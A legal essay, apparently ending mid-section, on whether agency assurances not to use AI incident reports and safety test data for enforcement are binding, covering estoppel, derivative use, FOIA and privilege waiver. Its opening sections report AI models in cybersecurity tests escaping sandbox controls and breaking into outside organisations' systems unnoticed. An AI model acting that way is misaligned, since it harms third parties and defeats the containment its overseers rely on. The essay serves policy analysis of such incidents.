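# Promises Not to Use AI Incident Reports and Safety Test Data for Enforcement: Are They Binding?

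## What a promise not to enforce is, and why reporting schemes make one

An AI incident report describes, for a public body or a database, an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Safety test data are a developer's records of testing what a system can do and how it behaves, usually before release. Governments want both, but companies hesitate to share them because a frank account of a failure can be used as evidence against whoever wrote it. An agency that asks for reports will therefore often say that it does not intend to punish anyone based on them.

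An agency can easily make such a statement and can often withdraw it just as easily. Whether a company can hold the agency to the statement depends largely on the statement's legal form. Courts have decided few if any cases about AI reports, and most of the relevant law comes from disputes over other information that people and businesses gave to the government. Below, "reporter" means the company or person that submits the material, and "submitted data" means everything the reporter hands over (incident reports, logs, test results, related documents), whether voluntarily or because it was required to.

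### What only the company knows

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 show how uneven access to information can be. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its own testing.

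Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had made contact with two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth case, found in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. A regulator that relied on complaints from victims would have waited a long time to learn of these incidents. No one in government knows how many similar events other developers have kept to themselves. Even California's new frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, according to KQED.

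*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, lists narrowing the information gap between government and industry among the main benefits of incident reporting. It also warns that compliance can be poor even when reporting is mandatory, as some evidence on the reporting of vaccine reactions suggests, and adds that reporting may work better alongside safe harbors or other incentives.

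### An example: the agent that got out

Suppose a developer reads the logs of a cybersecurity test and finds that its agent left the test environment and entered another company's system. The other company has not noticed. A federal agency has a form for reporting such events, where it states that it "does not intend" to use reports for enforcement and that it may change this policy at any time. The form is invented, but the rest of the example is close to what Anthropic found.

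The obvious legal risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Another lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law-firm alert, that switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks supports a plausible claim of recklessness. They add that a presidential order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. The other risk is a suit for ordinary negligence. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected such suits to depend on whether the developer took precautions against foreseeable harm. Foreseeability becomes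 easier to argue as incidents accumulate.

Against that background, here is what the developer has in its files.

| Item | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| Transcript of the agent's actions | That the agent got in, what it took or changed, and how much loss followed |
| The agent's written reasoning | Whether it registered that the target was real and carried on |
| The prompt and task instructions | What the developer told the agent to attack, and whether it set any limits |
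| Network settings and correspondence with the test supplier | Who left the route to the internet open |
| Records of the decision to reduce safeguards | Whether staff saw the risk and accepted it |
| Earlier safety test results | That the developer knew what the agent could do, and so could foresee a break-in |
| Timeline of discovery and notification | Delay in stopping the test or warning the victim |
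| Internal review of causes | Which precautions the developer itself thinks it missed |

Some of these records are less damaging than they look. The recklessness provision still requires that the access itself be intentional, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no court has yet ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system does the intruding. So it is unclear what a transcript of the system's incriminating reasoning would prove about the people who ran the test. The records of the safeguards decision could help or hurt the company. The same lawyers advise companies to write such records because a documented risk analysis can answer a charge of recklessness. The internal review is harder to defend against. Anthropic's public post, for instance, lists checks on internet access and live monitoring of logs among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.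 That list is useful to other developers, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it against Anthropic.

### Learning and accountability

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Such systems can aim to prevent incidents by learning from past ones (safety learning) or to hold those responsible for harm to account through corrective orders or penalties (accountability). Few systems achieve both, because the two aims call for opposite designs. A regulator that takes voluntary reports directly will not receive many if reporters expect fines.

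NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other aviation staff send in reports, NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports in enforcement actions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railroad regulator copied the model, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part. Protection from punishment is evidently not enough to bring in reports, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their technical details, would be more forthcoming than the railroads. Case studies of this kind also cannot show how much of aviation's success is due to the protection and how much to the FAA's early efforts to win the industry's support.

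There is better evidence that fear of liability keeps people quiet. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded reports from discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Those are stated intentions, and the fear is of private suits, which an agency's promise about its own enforcement would not stop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes firms suppressing forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

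There is also evidence for accountability. One study in Wei and Heim's review found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, notes that people harmed by an AI system often cannot bring a claim because they lack proof or do not know that an AI system was involved. Reports can give them that information, which worries those who file the reports.

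Public disclosure brings the same pressure. Less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under the hacking statute, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security. He also asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, the 1988 program whose author was convicted after it spread out of control.

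It is still unsettled which of these purposes AI reporting serves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the purpose of reports as an open question, and the purpose determines what information reporters are asked to provide. For incidents involving agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends collecting message histories, tool use, memory and permissions, and suggests that legal proceedings may need verifiable forensic evidence. A more detailed report is more useful both to engineers trying to learn from the incident and to prosecutors.

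An agency gives an assurance to encourage candour while keeping its enforcement powers in reserve. How well this works depends partly on whether reporting is voluntary. Under a voluntary scheme, the assurance is part of what the agency offers in exchange for the report, and a developer that distrusts the assurance can stay silent. Under a mandatory scheme, the developer must file anyway, so it will struggle to argue later that the assurance induced it to do so. But it still decides how much to write. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that answered vague federal demands for safety documents with denials and confusing language, and firms that keep fewer records for fear of litigation. Mandatory schemes mostly cover severe harm, while voluntary ones also pick up near misses, for which the literature broadly agrees that nobody should punish a reporter. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health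 Lens* (2026) goes further and suggests regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses.

Incident reports and safety test data also carry different risks for the developer. An incident report describes something that happened, perhaps to an identifiable victim. Test data describe what a system did under trial conditions, and they may reveal no violation when the developer submits them. But if the agent later breaks into someone's network, those results are evidence of what the developer knew. In the example, the two categories overlap because the incident took place during a test, and an assurance that mentions only "incident reports" might not cover the earlier test results.

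### Five statements that are easy to confuse

Agencies and legislatures use several kinds of wording to reassure reporters. The sample sentences here are invented.

- An assurance is a statement of policy about what the agency means to do: "The agency does not intend to use reports submitted on this form for enforcement." It describes a plan and leaves the agency's powers where they were.
- A use restriction is a rule in a statute, regulation or contract that forbids certain uses of submitted data: "The agency shall not use a report as evidence in an action for civil penalties against the reporter."
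- A safe harbor removes or reduces liability for those who meet stated conditions: "A developer that reports an intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it is not liable for civil penalties arising from that intrusion."
- A promise of confidentiality limits who may see the material: "The agency will not disclose this report outside the agency." Officials inside the agency can still read it and open a case.
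- A statement that a report is not an admission preserves the reporter's right to contest fault: "Submitting this report is not an admission of liability." The agency remains free to prove fault with the attached logs.

The differences show up if the victim in the example finds the intrusion on its own and complains to the agency. A safe harbor would still protect the developer if it had reported in time, because the protection covers the event. A use restriction on the report would not stop the agency from building a case on the victim's evidence, and confidentiality would be irrelevant. As for admissions, Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and one about the likely cause. A developer would find it hard to answer those questions without conceding something, so it has good reason to want the disclaimer,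 but its answers would still be in the report.

### The power to hold back

An assurance rests on enforcement discretion, an agency's freedom to decide whether to act against a suspected violation. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death-row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved. The FDA declined, and an appeals court held the refusal unlawful. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision.

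The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The agency is better placed than a judge to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it is likely to win, whether the case fits its priorities and whether it has the staff. When it declines to act, it usually does not coerce anyone. Its choice also resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which has long belonged to the executive. The presumption does not hold where Congress has set guidelines for enforcement. The Court did not decide what happens if an agency adopts a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it abdicates its duties. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), a law review article, finds that the Court gave conflicting signals about the limits of the power not to enforce, both before and after the decision.

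The reasoning in *Chaney* carries over fairly directly to an agency that holds back and then changes its mind, though the case does not discuss that situation. A decision not to enforce leaves the statute as it was, so the conduct is still a violation. The reasons for holding back, such as budgets, priorities and the odds of winning, can change with a new year or a new administration. An agency that declines a case because it has better uses for its lawyers may bring it later when it has more of them, within whatever time limit the law sets.

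Once an agency acts, the Supreme Court observed, a court has something to review, at least to see whether the agency exceeded its statutory powers. The developer in the example could then complain to a judge about the broken assurance, and might plead estoppel, the doctrine that stops a party from going back on a statement on which another reasonably relied to its harm. But the wording of the assurance could be a problem. In *Chaney*, the prisoners had pointed to an FDA policy statement that mentioned an obligation to investigate. The Court found it "singularly unhelpful" because the language was vague, the rule to which the FDA had attached it never took effect, and it conflicted with a formal rule that reserved the agency's discretion. The ruling does not decide the reporter's case, since the prisoners wanted to force enforcement and a reporter wants to prevent it, but it suggests that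 a court might give little weight to a loosely worded sentence on a form.

### Non-binding and revocable

People often confuse "non-binding" with "revocable". A promise is non-binding if no court will enforce it, and revocable if whoever made it can withdraw it. A regulation that bars an agency from using reports is both binding and revocable, because the agency must follow it while it is in force but can amend it through the proper procedure. An official who tells a conference "we will never use these reports against you" has reserved no right to withdraw the promise, but quite possibly no court would enforce it. A contract that gives the agency no right to terminate may be both binding and irrevocable.

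The form in the example is revocable on its face, but that doesn't settle whether it is binding. The clause "may change this policy at any time" doesn't specify whether a change applies to reports the agency already holds. Suppose the developer files a report on Monday and the agency withdraws the policy on Friday. If the withdrawal applies only to later reports, the developer keeps the protection it was offered. If it also applies to Monday's report, the developer has handed over its transcripts, its safeguards records and its own list of missed precautions, and received no protection in return.

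## Who is bound by a promise, and which uses it covers

A developer may still end up in court even if the agency fully honors its assurance. Only the agency made the promise on the form, not federal prosecutors, state officials or the company whose network the AI agent entered. The agency itself may also feel free to contact the victim after reading the report and build a case from the victim's own records.

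### One office's promise

The closest body of law concerns deals between federal prosecutors and defendants. These deals are firmer than an assurance because the defendant gives something up in return and courts enforce them largely as contracts. But many bind only one office. The Justice Department brings most federal prosecutions through US Attorneys, each responsible for one district.

In *United States v. Annabi* (1985), the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York and two nearby states, applied the existing rule that a plea agreement binds only the office that made it, unless it "affirmatively appears" that the parties meant more. Sami and Nedam Annabi had flown into Kennedy Airport in 1982 with four kilograms of heroin. They pleaded guilty to one charge in the Eastern District of New York, and the prosecutor told the judge that "the Government" would drop two others.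 Prosecutors in the neighbouring Southern District then charged them with a wider conspiracy that included the airport episode. The court allowed the new case to proceed, though it admitted that one might expect a promise by "the Government" to bind the government everywhere. The new charges also covered two further years of conduct, so the court did not regard them as the charges the first office had dropped. A developer could face the same problem if its agent's access to the victim's network continued after the period that its report described.

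The same rule decided a much better-known case. In 2007 the US Attorney's office for the Southern District of Florida signed a non-prosecution agreement with the financier Jeffrey Epstein, whom it was investigating for sexual abuse of girls. Epstein agreed to plead guilty to two state offences, and "the United States" agreed not to charge his potential co-conspirators. In 2020 prosecutors in New York charged Ghislaine Maxwell over her part in the abuse. A jury convicted her, and she argued on appeal that the agreement barred the prosecution.

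In *United States v. Maxwell* (2024), the Second Circuit rejected the argument that Epstein's agreement with federal prosecutors in Florida also bound those in New York. Where the agreement addressed its own scope, it limited Epstein's protection to "this District". Justice Department policy at the time did not let one office bind another without written approval from the other office or from the head of the department's Criminal Division. No evidence showed that the New York office had approved the deal, and the head of the Criminal Division told investigators that she had played no part in it.

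The appeals courts disagree about which prosecutors a promise binds by default, as Sauer, Galeotti and Sachs (2025) acknowledged in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* when Ghislaine Maxwell asked the Supreme Court to hear her case. The Second and Seventh Circuits presume that a prosecutor who promises something for "the United States" binds only one office. The Third, Fourth and Eighth Circuits presume that the promise binds every US Attorney unless the agreement provides otherwise. In the case that set the Third Circuit's rule, the defendants had tried and failed to include prosecutors in western Pennsylvania in a global settlement. They made a deal in Ohio instead, and the Third Circuit still held the Pennsylvania prosecutors to it. Maxwell's lawyers argued in their *Reply in Support of Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that trust in the system collapses if such promises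 change meaning from one part of the country to another. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on October 6, 2025, according to the docket for *Ghislaine Maxwell, Petitioner v. United States* (2025). Because that refusal was not a ruling on the merits, it did not resolve the disagreement.

Even the more generous presumption would do little for a reporter, because it applies when a US Attorney contracts on behalf of "the United States", and the form in the example refers to "the agency". Sauer and colleagues argued that the Florida office could not have bound New York even if it had tried, because an agent cannot commit its principal to things outside its authority. By the same logic, someone in the reporting office who tells a caller that "we would never go after you for this" may be unable to commit the enforcement lawyers. According to the government's brief, the parties control the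 scope of an agreement, so a company that wants protection from a second office should have that office named in the text and get its approval in writing.

### Other agencies and other governments

John Rourke, a pilot, pleaded guilty in Chicago in 1984 to a marijuana conspiracy. The prosecutor told the court that "the government" had agreed to take no action over Rourke's pilot's licence. Two years later the FAA revoked it, citing the conviction.

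In *United States v. Rourke*, Judge Coffey (1996) held that nobody had broken the agreement. The day after the hearing, the prosecutor had sent a letter attributing the promise to the "United States Attorney", and Rourke's lawyer had not objected. The FAA could have learned of the conviction from public records, and Rourke had no evidence that the prosecutors had told the agency. The court also saw no way to make the FAA return the licence, even if the prosecutors had broken their promise. Judge Bauer reluctantly agreed with the result. He doubted that ordinary people know that "the government" can mean one prosecutor's office, and he thought Rourke had suffered a wrong that the court could not repair.

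Rourke's later plea deal in Oklahoma was better worded, because prosecutors promised not to start proceedings over the licence or urge the FAA to do so. A similar promise not to refer reports to other agencies would give the developer something the form lacks, although another agency could still act on what it discovered for itself, as Coffey observed of the Oklahoma deal. The promise would have some force, since the same court found a breach in an earlier case where prosecutors had promised to offer nothing damaging at sentencing and then gave their whole file to the probation office.

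Courts have split over whether prosecutors can bind other agencies. The Eighth and Ninth Circuits held that a US Attorney could bind the immigration service. The Eleventh Circuit's majority disagreed in *San Pedro v. United States* (1996), and a dissenting judge complained that no court had established what the government's agents told the defendant during negotiations. Such conversations are hard to reconstruct years later, which is a good reason not to rely on assurances given by telephone.

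The Justice Department is the most worrying of these other bodies for the developer because it prosecutes violations of the federal hacking statute, which the agency that issued the form does not do. An agency can keep its promise not to use the report for its own enforcement and still send prosecutors a copy, unless a statute or the promise itself forbids it.

State attorneys general enforce state law, and a federal agency's statement of policy does not restrain them. Some states, including New York with its own enforcement unit, are preparing to use that power on AI companies. One constitutional protection does apply across state and federal governments. In *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), the Supreme Court held that when a state compels a witness to testify under immunity, federal prosecutors may not use the testimony or evidence derived from it. But that rule protects people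 whom the government has forced to speak despite their privilege against self-incrimination. A company that volunteers a report has not been forced to speak, and companies do not have that privilege.

An American agency's policy does not bind a European regulator, which can demand the logs itself if the developer does business in Europe. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that fear of prosecution abroad does not entitle even an individual to refuse to testify.

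Congress can ask the agency for the report or subpoena the developer. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold some records from the public, but it expressly gives them no authority to withhold anything from Congress. A committee might then publish what it receives.

Private plaintiffs hardly need the agency's copy. If the company that the agent broke into sues, its lawyers can demand the original transcripts and network settings from the developer in discovery, even if the developer has already sent copies to the agency.

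### Using the report to find other evidence

Derivative use means using submitted data to find other evidence, rather than as evidence itself. In the leading case, a federal grand jury in California subpoenaed witnesses in 1971. The government expected them to invoke their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so it obtained an order granting them immunity. The immunity statute barred prosecutors from using the testimony, or anything derived from it directly or indirectly, against the witnesses in a criminal case. The witnesses still refused to answer. They argued that only complete immunity from prosecution for the offences they would discuss (transactional immunity) could replace their right to stay silent.

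Justice Powell, writing for the Supreme Court in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), disagreed. A ban on use and derivative use leaves the witness in about the same position as if the witness had stayed silent. The ban on derivative use is essential. In 1892 the Court had found an earlier immunity statute inadequate because it excluded the testimony but let prosecutors use it to search for other evidence. Under the newer statute, prosecutors may not use the testimony as an "investigatory lead", or use evidence they found by focusing on the witness because of what the witness disclosed.

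The witnesses objected that nobody could trace all the subtle ways a prosecutor might benefit from their testimony. Powell answered by putting the burden of proof on the prosecution. The defendant has to show only that he testified under immunity about related matters. The prosecution must then prove that its evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought this inadequate because only the prosecutors know how they obtained their evidence. The burden can still be heavy. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity on national television. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990, largely because the trial judge had not established that witnesses' evidence was unaffected by his testimony.

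In the running example, the agency could attach the report to a complaint, which would be direct use. It could also call the victim company named in the report, obtain its server logs and sue the developer based on those logs. Or it could move the developer to the top of its inspection list because of the report and find an unrelated violation. *Kastigar* would forbid all three uses in a criminal case against an immunised witness. An assurance against using "reports" for enforcement would forbid the first, but whether it forbids the other two is open to argument. For the second use, the developer would say that the agency had used the report to find the victim, and the agency would reply that its evidence was the victim's logs.

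The developer would probably also have to prove its side of that argument. An assurance does not assign the burden of proof, and the agency holds the documents that would show how the investigation began. The developer can at least keep a dated copy of what it submitted, including follow-up emails and notes of calls, though a promise about "reports" may not cover those emails and notes. Statutes can settle the matter more clearly by banning derivative or regulatory use outright. Even full *Kastigar* protection applies only in criminal cases, so it would not prevent a civil fine.

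### Why a company cannot plead the Fifth

Unlike an individual, a company that distrusts an assurance cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation may not use this right to refuse to produce its books, because the state created it and keeps a right to inspect it. Later decisions extended the rule to labour unions and to a three-partner law firm.

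The person who keeps a company's records also cannot refuse to produce them on the ground of self-incrimination. Randy Braswell owned all the shares of one small company and ran another through it. His wife and mother sat on the boards but had no authority over the business. When a grand jury subpoenaed the companies' records, he argued that handing them over would amount to testimony against himself. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). The Court reasoned that someone who holds company records acts for the company, so producing them is the company's act, and a company has no privilege against self-incrimination. The majority also worried that any other rule would hamper the prosecution of white-collar crime. But it barred prosecutors from using the fact that a particular person produced the records as evidence against that person.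 If Braswell had never incorporated, he could have tried to show that producing the records would incriminate him. The Justice Department (2019) defended applying the rule to limited liability companies and to firms with a single owner.

An engineer who ran the cybersecurity test could therefore refuse to answer questions that might incriminate her, but the developer would still have to produce the transcripts if a grand jury subpoenaed them. An individual witness gets protection against derivative use in exchange for giving up a constitutional right. The developer has no such right, so it has only the protection that the assurance or a statute provides.

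### Exceptions and duration

Assurances often exclude crimes, deliberate violations or accidents. An exception for crimes would remove much of the protection in the example, because the developer is mainly worried about a criminal statute. An exception for deliberate conduct would lead to a dispute over whether the developer acted deliberately when it reduced the model's safeguards. False statements are not protected, even if the form doesn't mention them. Even the immunity statute in *Kastigar* allowed prosecution for perjury, and federal law separately makes it a crime to lie to an agency.

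An assurance about one incident may also leave the agency free to act on other grounds. In Rourke's case, the FAA told his lawyer that it could rely on a second drug conviction, in Virginia, where the prosecutor had promised nothing about the licence. Similarly, an agency might take no action over a reported break-in but charge the developer over weak network controls that an inspector found later.

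An assurance that lasts two years may also do no more than postpone a case against the reporter, because the federal government generally has five years to bring a criminal charge or seek a civil penalty, and longer for some offences. The submitted data can remain in its files throughout.

### Requests from the public

Anyone, including a journalist, a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer, may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential". Most of the litigation has been about the word "confidential".

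One of the main cases, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), was about safety reports. A nuclear industry body had been giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on events at power plants, on the understanding that the commission would not publish them, and an advocacy group asked for copies. The federal appeals court in Washington allowed the commission to withhold them. It held that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company does not customarily release it to the public. The court kept an older, stricter test for information that a company had to provide, so voluntary reports were better protected. Under that test, as the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains, information was confidential only if releasing it would make such information harder for the government to obtain or cause the company substantial competitive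 harm.

The Supreme Court rejected the stricter test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps. The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret, and saw no persuasive reason to read the word differently for voluntary and required submissions. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, because the government had long promised the stores secrecy.

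That open question matters for the developer, because its form promises restraint in enforcement but doesn't mention confidentiality. The Justice Department advises agencies that an assurance of privacy can be implied, such as by a long practice of protecting similar records, and that a notice of planned publication defeats the claim. Under the department's *Step-by-Step Guide*, a company does not lose the exemption just because the government gave no assurance. Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required*, a law-firm note, describes trial judges in Washington who declined to require an assurance in every case. The developer therefore has a decent argument for the exemption with the current form, but a sentence promising confidentiality would make that argument unnecessary.

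It also matters whether the company itself keeps the information private. If it publishes a post about the incident, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, it can hardly call the same facts private. The government's assertion that information was kept private may not be enough either. In July 2025, a court refused to grant the Labor Department judgment on its argument that tobacco growers had kept their buyers' names confidential, according to Public Citizen.

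The proper scope of the exemption is disputed. Justice Breyer's partial dissent, as summarised in the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), would have required genuine harm to the owner's business, beyond embarrassment. Varadarajan (2024) argues in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that the *Argus Leader* decision has made it easier for firms to hide health risks and failures of oversight, and welcomes two appeals court decisions that read the exemption more narrowly. Requesters can also rely on a 2016 amendment, under which an agency must reasonably foresee harm before it withholds a record. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit applied that requirement to Exemption 4 and looked for harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. An agency might therefore be unable to withhold an internal review that is merely embarrassing.

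### Giving the agency a lawyer's work

If the developer's lawyers ran the internal review to give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, attorney-client privilege or a related protection for lawyers' preparatory work may let the developer withhold it from opponents. Giving the review to the agency usually ends that protection, because most federal appeals courts reject "selective waiver", the idea that a company can share privileged material with the government and still withhold it from everyone else.

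Qwest, a telecommunications company under federal investigation, gave the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission about 220,000 pages of privileged documents under written confidentiality agreements. Shareholders suing the company asked for the same pages. In *In re Qwest* (2006), the Tenth Circuit let stand an order to produce them. The court noted that the agreements left the agencies considerable freedom to use and share the material. It also doubted that companies would stop cooperating without selective waiver, which lets a company show privileged documents to an agency and still withhold them from others, since Qwest had cooperated without any guarantee of it.

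The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), after a lawyer had given documents to federal prosecutors who promised in writing to limit further disclosure. The court reasoned that privilege exists so that clients will be frank with their lawyers, and that sharing the results with prosecutors does not serve that purpose. A private agreement with the government could not create a new privilege, and Congress had considered selective waiver and declined to adopt it. A subpoena for the documents did not change the result, because the lawyer had asked for it. The Eighth Circuit has taken the opposite view since 1978, reasoning that companies might otherwise hesitate to hire outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

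Congress has made an exception to privilege waiver for banks that share privileged documents with their regulators, but AI developers have no general equivalent. Under a federal evidence rule, a waiver by intentional disclosure to a federal agency extends to undisclosed documents on the same subject only if fairness requires a court to consider them together with the disclosed ones. It is safer for a developer to give the agency a factual account without its lawyers' analysis, because the underlying facts were never privileged.

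### What the assurance does in the example

The table assumes that the agency keeps the promise on its form and that no statute adds to it.

| Possible user | Route to the data | Effect of the agency's assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's enforcement staff | The report itself | Rules out using the report as evidence; its effect on leads and inspections is arguable |
| Justice Department prosecutors | A referral, or a grand jury subpoena to the developer | None, unless the department joined in the promise |
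| Another federal regulator | A copy from the agency, or its own demand | None; a promise not to refer reports would close the first route |
| State attorney general | A shared copy, or a state subpoena | None |
| Foreign regulator | Cooperation with the agency, or its own legal powers | None |
| Congress | A request to the agency, or a subpoena to the developer | None |
| The hacked company and other private plaintiffs | Discovery from the developer | None; privileged material that the developer gave the agency is probably open to them too |
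| Journalists and competitors | A freedom of information request | None; a promise of privacy would strengthen the case for withholding |

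## When courts hold the government to its promise

Suppose the agency in the example withdraws its policy and seeks civil penalties over the break-in, with the developer's report as its main exhibit. The developer will argue that it filed the report only because the agency had said it did not intend to use reports this way. American judges usually reject arguments like this, which they have heard from farmers, pensioners, polluters and marijuana sellers. Most of the exceptions involve an official who told someone that their conduct was legal, or who made a specific promise to get information.

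### Estoppel against the government

Estoppel between private parties requires a definite statement by someone who has reason to expect the listener to rely on it. The listener must reasonably rely on it and end up worse off. If an insurance company's agent assures a farmer that his crop is covered, the company may have to pay for the crop even though the policy excludes it.

A government insurer does not have to honor its agent's assurance that a crop is insurable if its published regulations exclude that crop. In the spring of 1945, Idaho farmers named Merrill applied to the government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee acting as the corporation's agent that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had been planted with winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most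 of it in July, and the corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. In *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court assumed that a private insurer would have lost this case but ruled for the corporation. The regulations had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and by statute, publication there gives everyone legal notice of them.

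Four of the nine justices dissented. Justice Jackson thought that a farmer who kept up with the Federal Register "would never get time to plant any crops". Justice Holmes had once written that people must turn square corners when they deal with the government, and Jackson saw "no reason why the square corners should constitute a one-way street".

The next important case involved a non-profit provider of home health care. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, paid the provider through Travelers, a private insurer that handled claims for the government. The provider asked whether it could bill Medicare for salaries that another federal grant already covered. Travelers' Medicare manager said yes and confirmed it several times later, always orally. The advice was wrong, and by the time the government demanded $71,480 back, the provider had spent the money on a large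 expansion. It had made about 4,000 home visits in 1974 and more than 81,000 over the next three years.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the provider in *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) because the provider could not meet even the traditional elements of estoppel. It had lost only money that it should never have received. Its reliance was also unreasonable, since it knew that Travelers passed questions to the government and could not settle them, yet it never asked the government directly. The Court also considered it important that the advice was oral, because an official who has to write advice down must think about it, and other people can then check it.

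Charles Richmond was a former Navy welder with poor eyesight who drew a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. When he had the chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist told him that he would lose it only if he went over the limit two years in a row, and gave him an official form that stated the same rule. But Congress had changed the rule in 1982 so that one year over the limit was enough. Richmond went over the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

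The Supreme Court held in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) that Richmond could not recover the money. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as Congress provides by law, and the law did not allow payment to people in his position. The Court also feared that if bad advice could create a right to payment, agencies would protect themselves by giving the public less advice.

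Many appeals courts require "affirmative misconduct" by an official in addition to the traditional elements. The idea comes from a remark in a 1961 citizenship case. A consular official had wrongly told a pregnant American abroad that she could not travel home, and her son was born abroad without American citizenship. The Supreme Court observed that this "falls far short of misconduct such as might prevent" the government from relying on the son's place of birth. Later opinions repeated the suggestion while rejecting each claim, and the Supreme Court complained in *Richmond* that lower courts had taken it as an invitation to look for a suitable case. Courts have not settled what the phrase means. The appeals court in *Community Health Services* found affirmative misconduct in Travelers' wrong advice and its failure to refer the question to the government. The appeals court in *Richmond* found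 it in the outdated form. The Supreme Court reversed both decisions on other grounds.

By 1990 the Supreme Court had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. Lower courts took these reversals into account. In *Home Savings and Loan Association of Lawton Oklahoma v. P Nimmo*, for example, the Tenth Circuit withdrew its own estoppel ruling after *Community Health Services* and said it would help if the Supreme Court clarified the point.

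The main reason for this hostility is the separation of powers. The legal scholar Zachary Price argues in *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017) that a binding promise not to enforce a law is indistinguishable from a change in the law. An official who could make such a promise could in effect repeal a statute, at least for everyone who relied on the promise, and one administration could give away the enforcement powers of the next. Price traces the concern back to the English kings, who claimed a power to suspend statutes or excuse individuals from them. The US Constitution instead requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. In an 1806 trial, a man charged with preparing a military expedition against a friendly country wanted to show that the administration had known and approved. Justice Paterson thought the evidence irrelevant, because the president could not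 authorise what Congress had forbidden.

*Richmond* left open whether estoppel can ever succeed against the government when the claimant is not asking for money that Congress has withheld. The government had urged the Court to rule out estoppel entirely, both in *Richmond* and earlier in *Community Health Services*. The Court declined both times, and in *Community Health Services* it mentioned citizens' interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government. The developer's claim would fall within the question left open, because it asks the judge to refuse a penalty or exclude a report, and neither would take money out of the Treasury. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Estoppel*, an archived entry in its manual for civil lawyers, cites immigration cases in which estoppel failed even though no public money was at stake.

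### When an official says that something is legal

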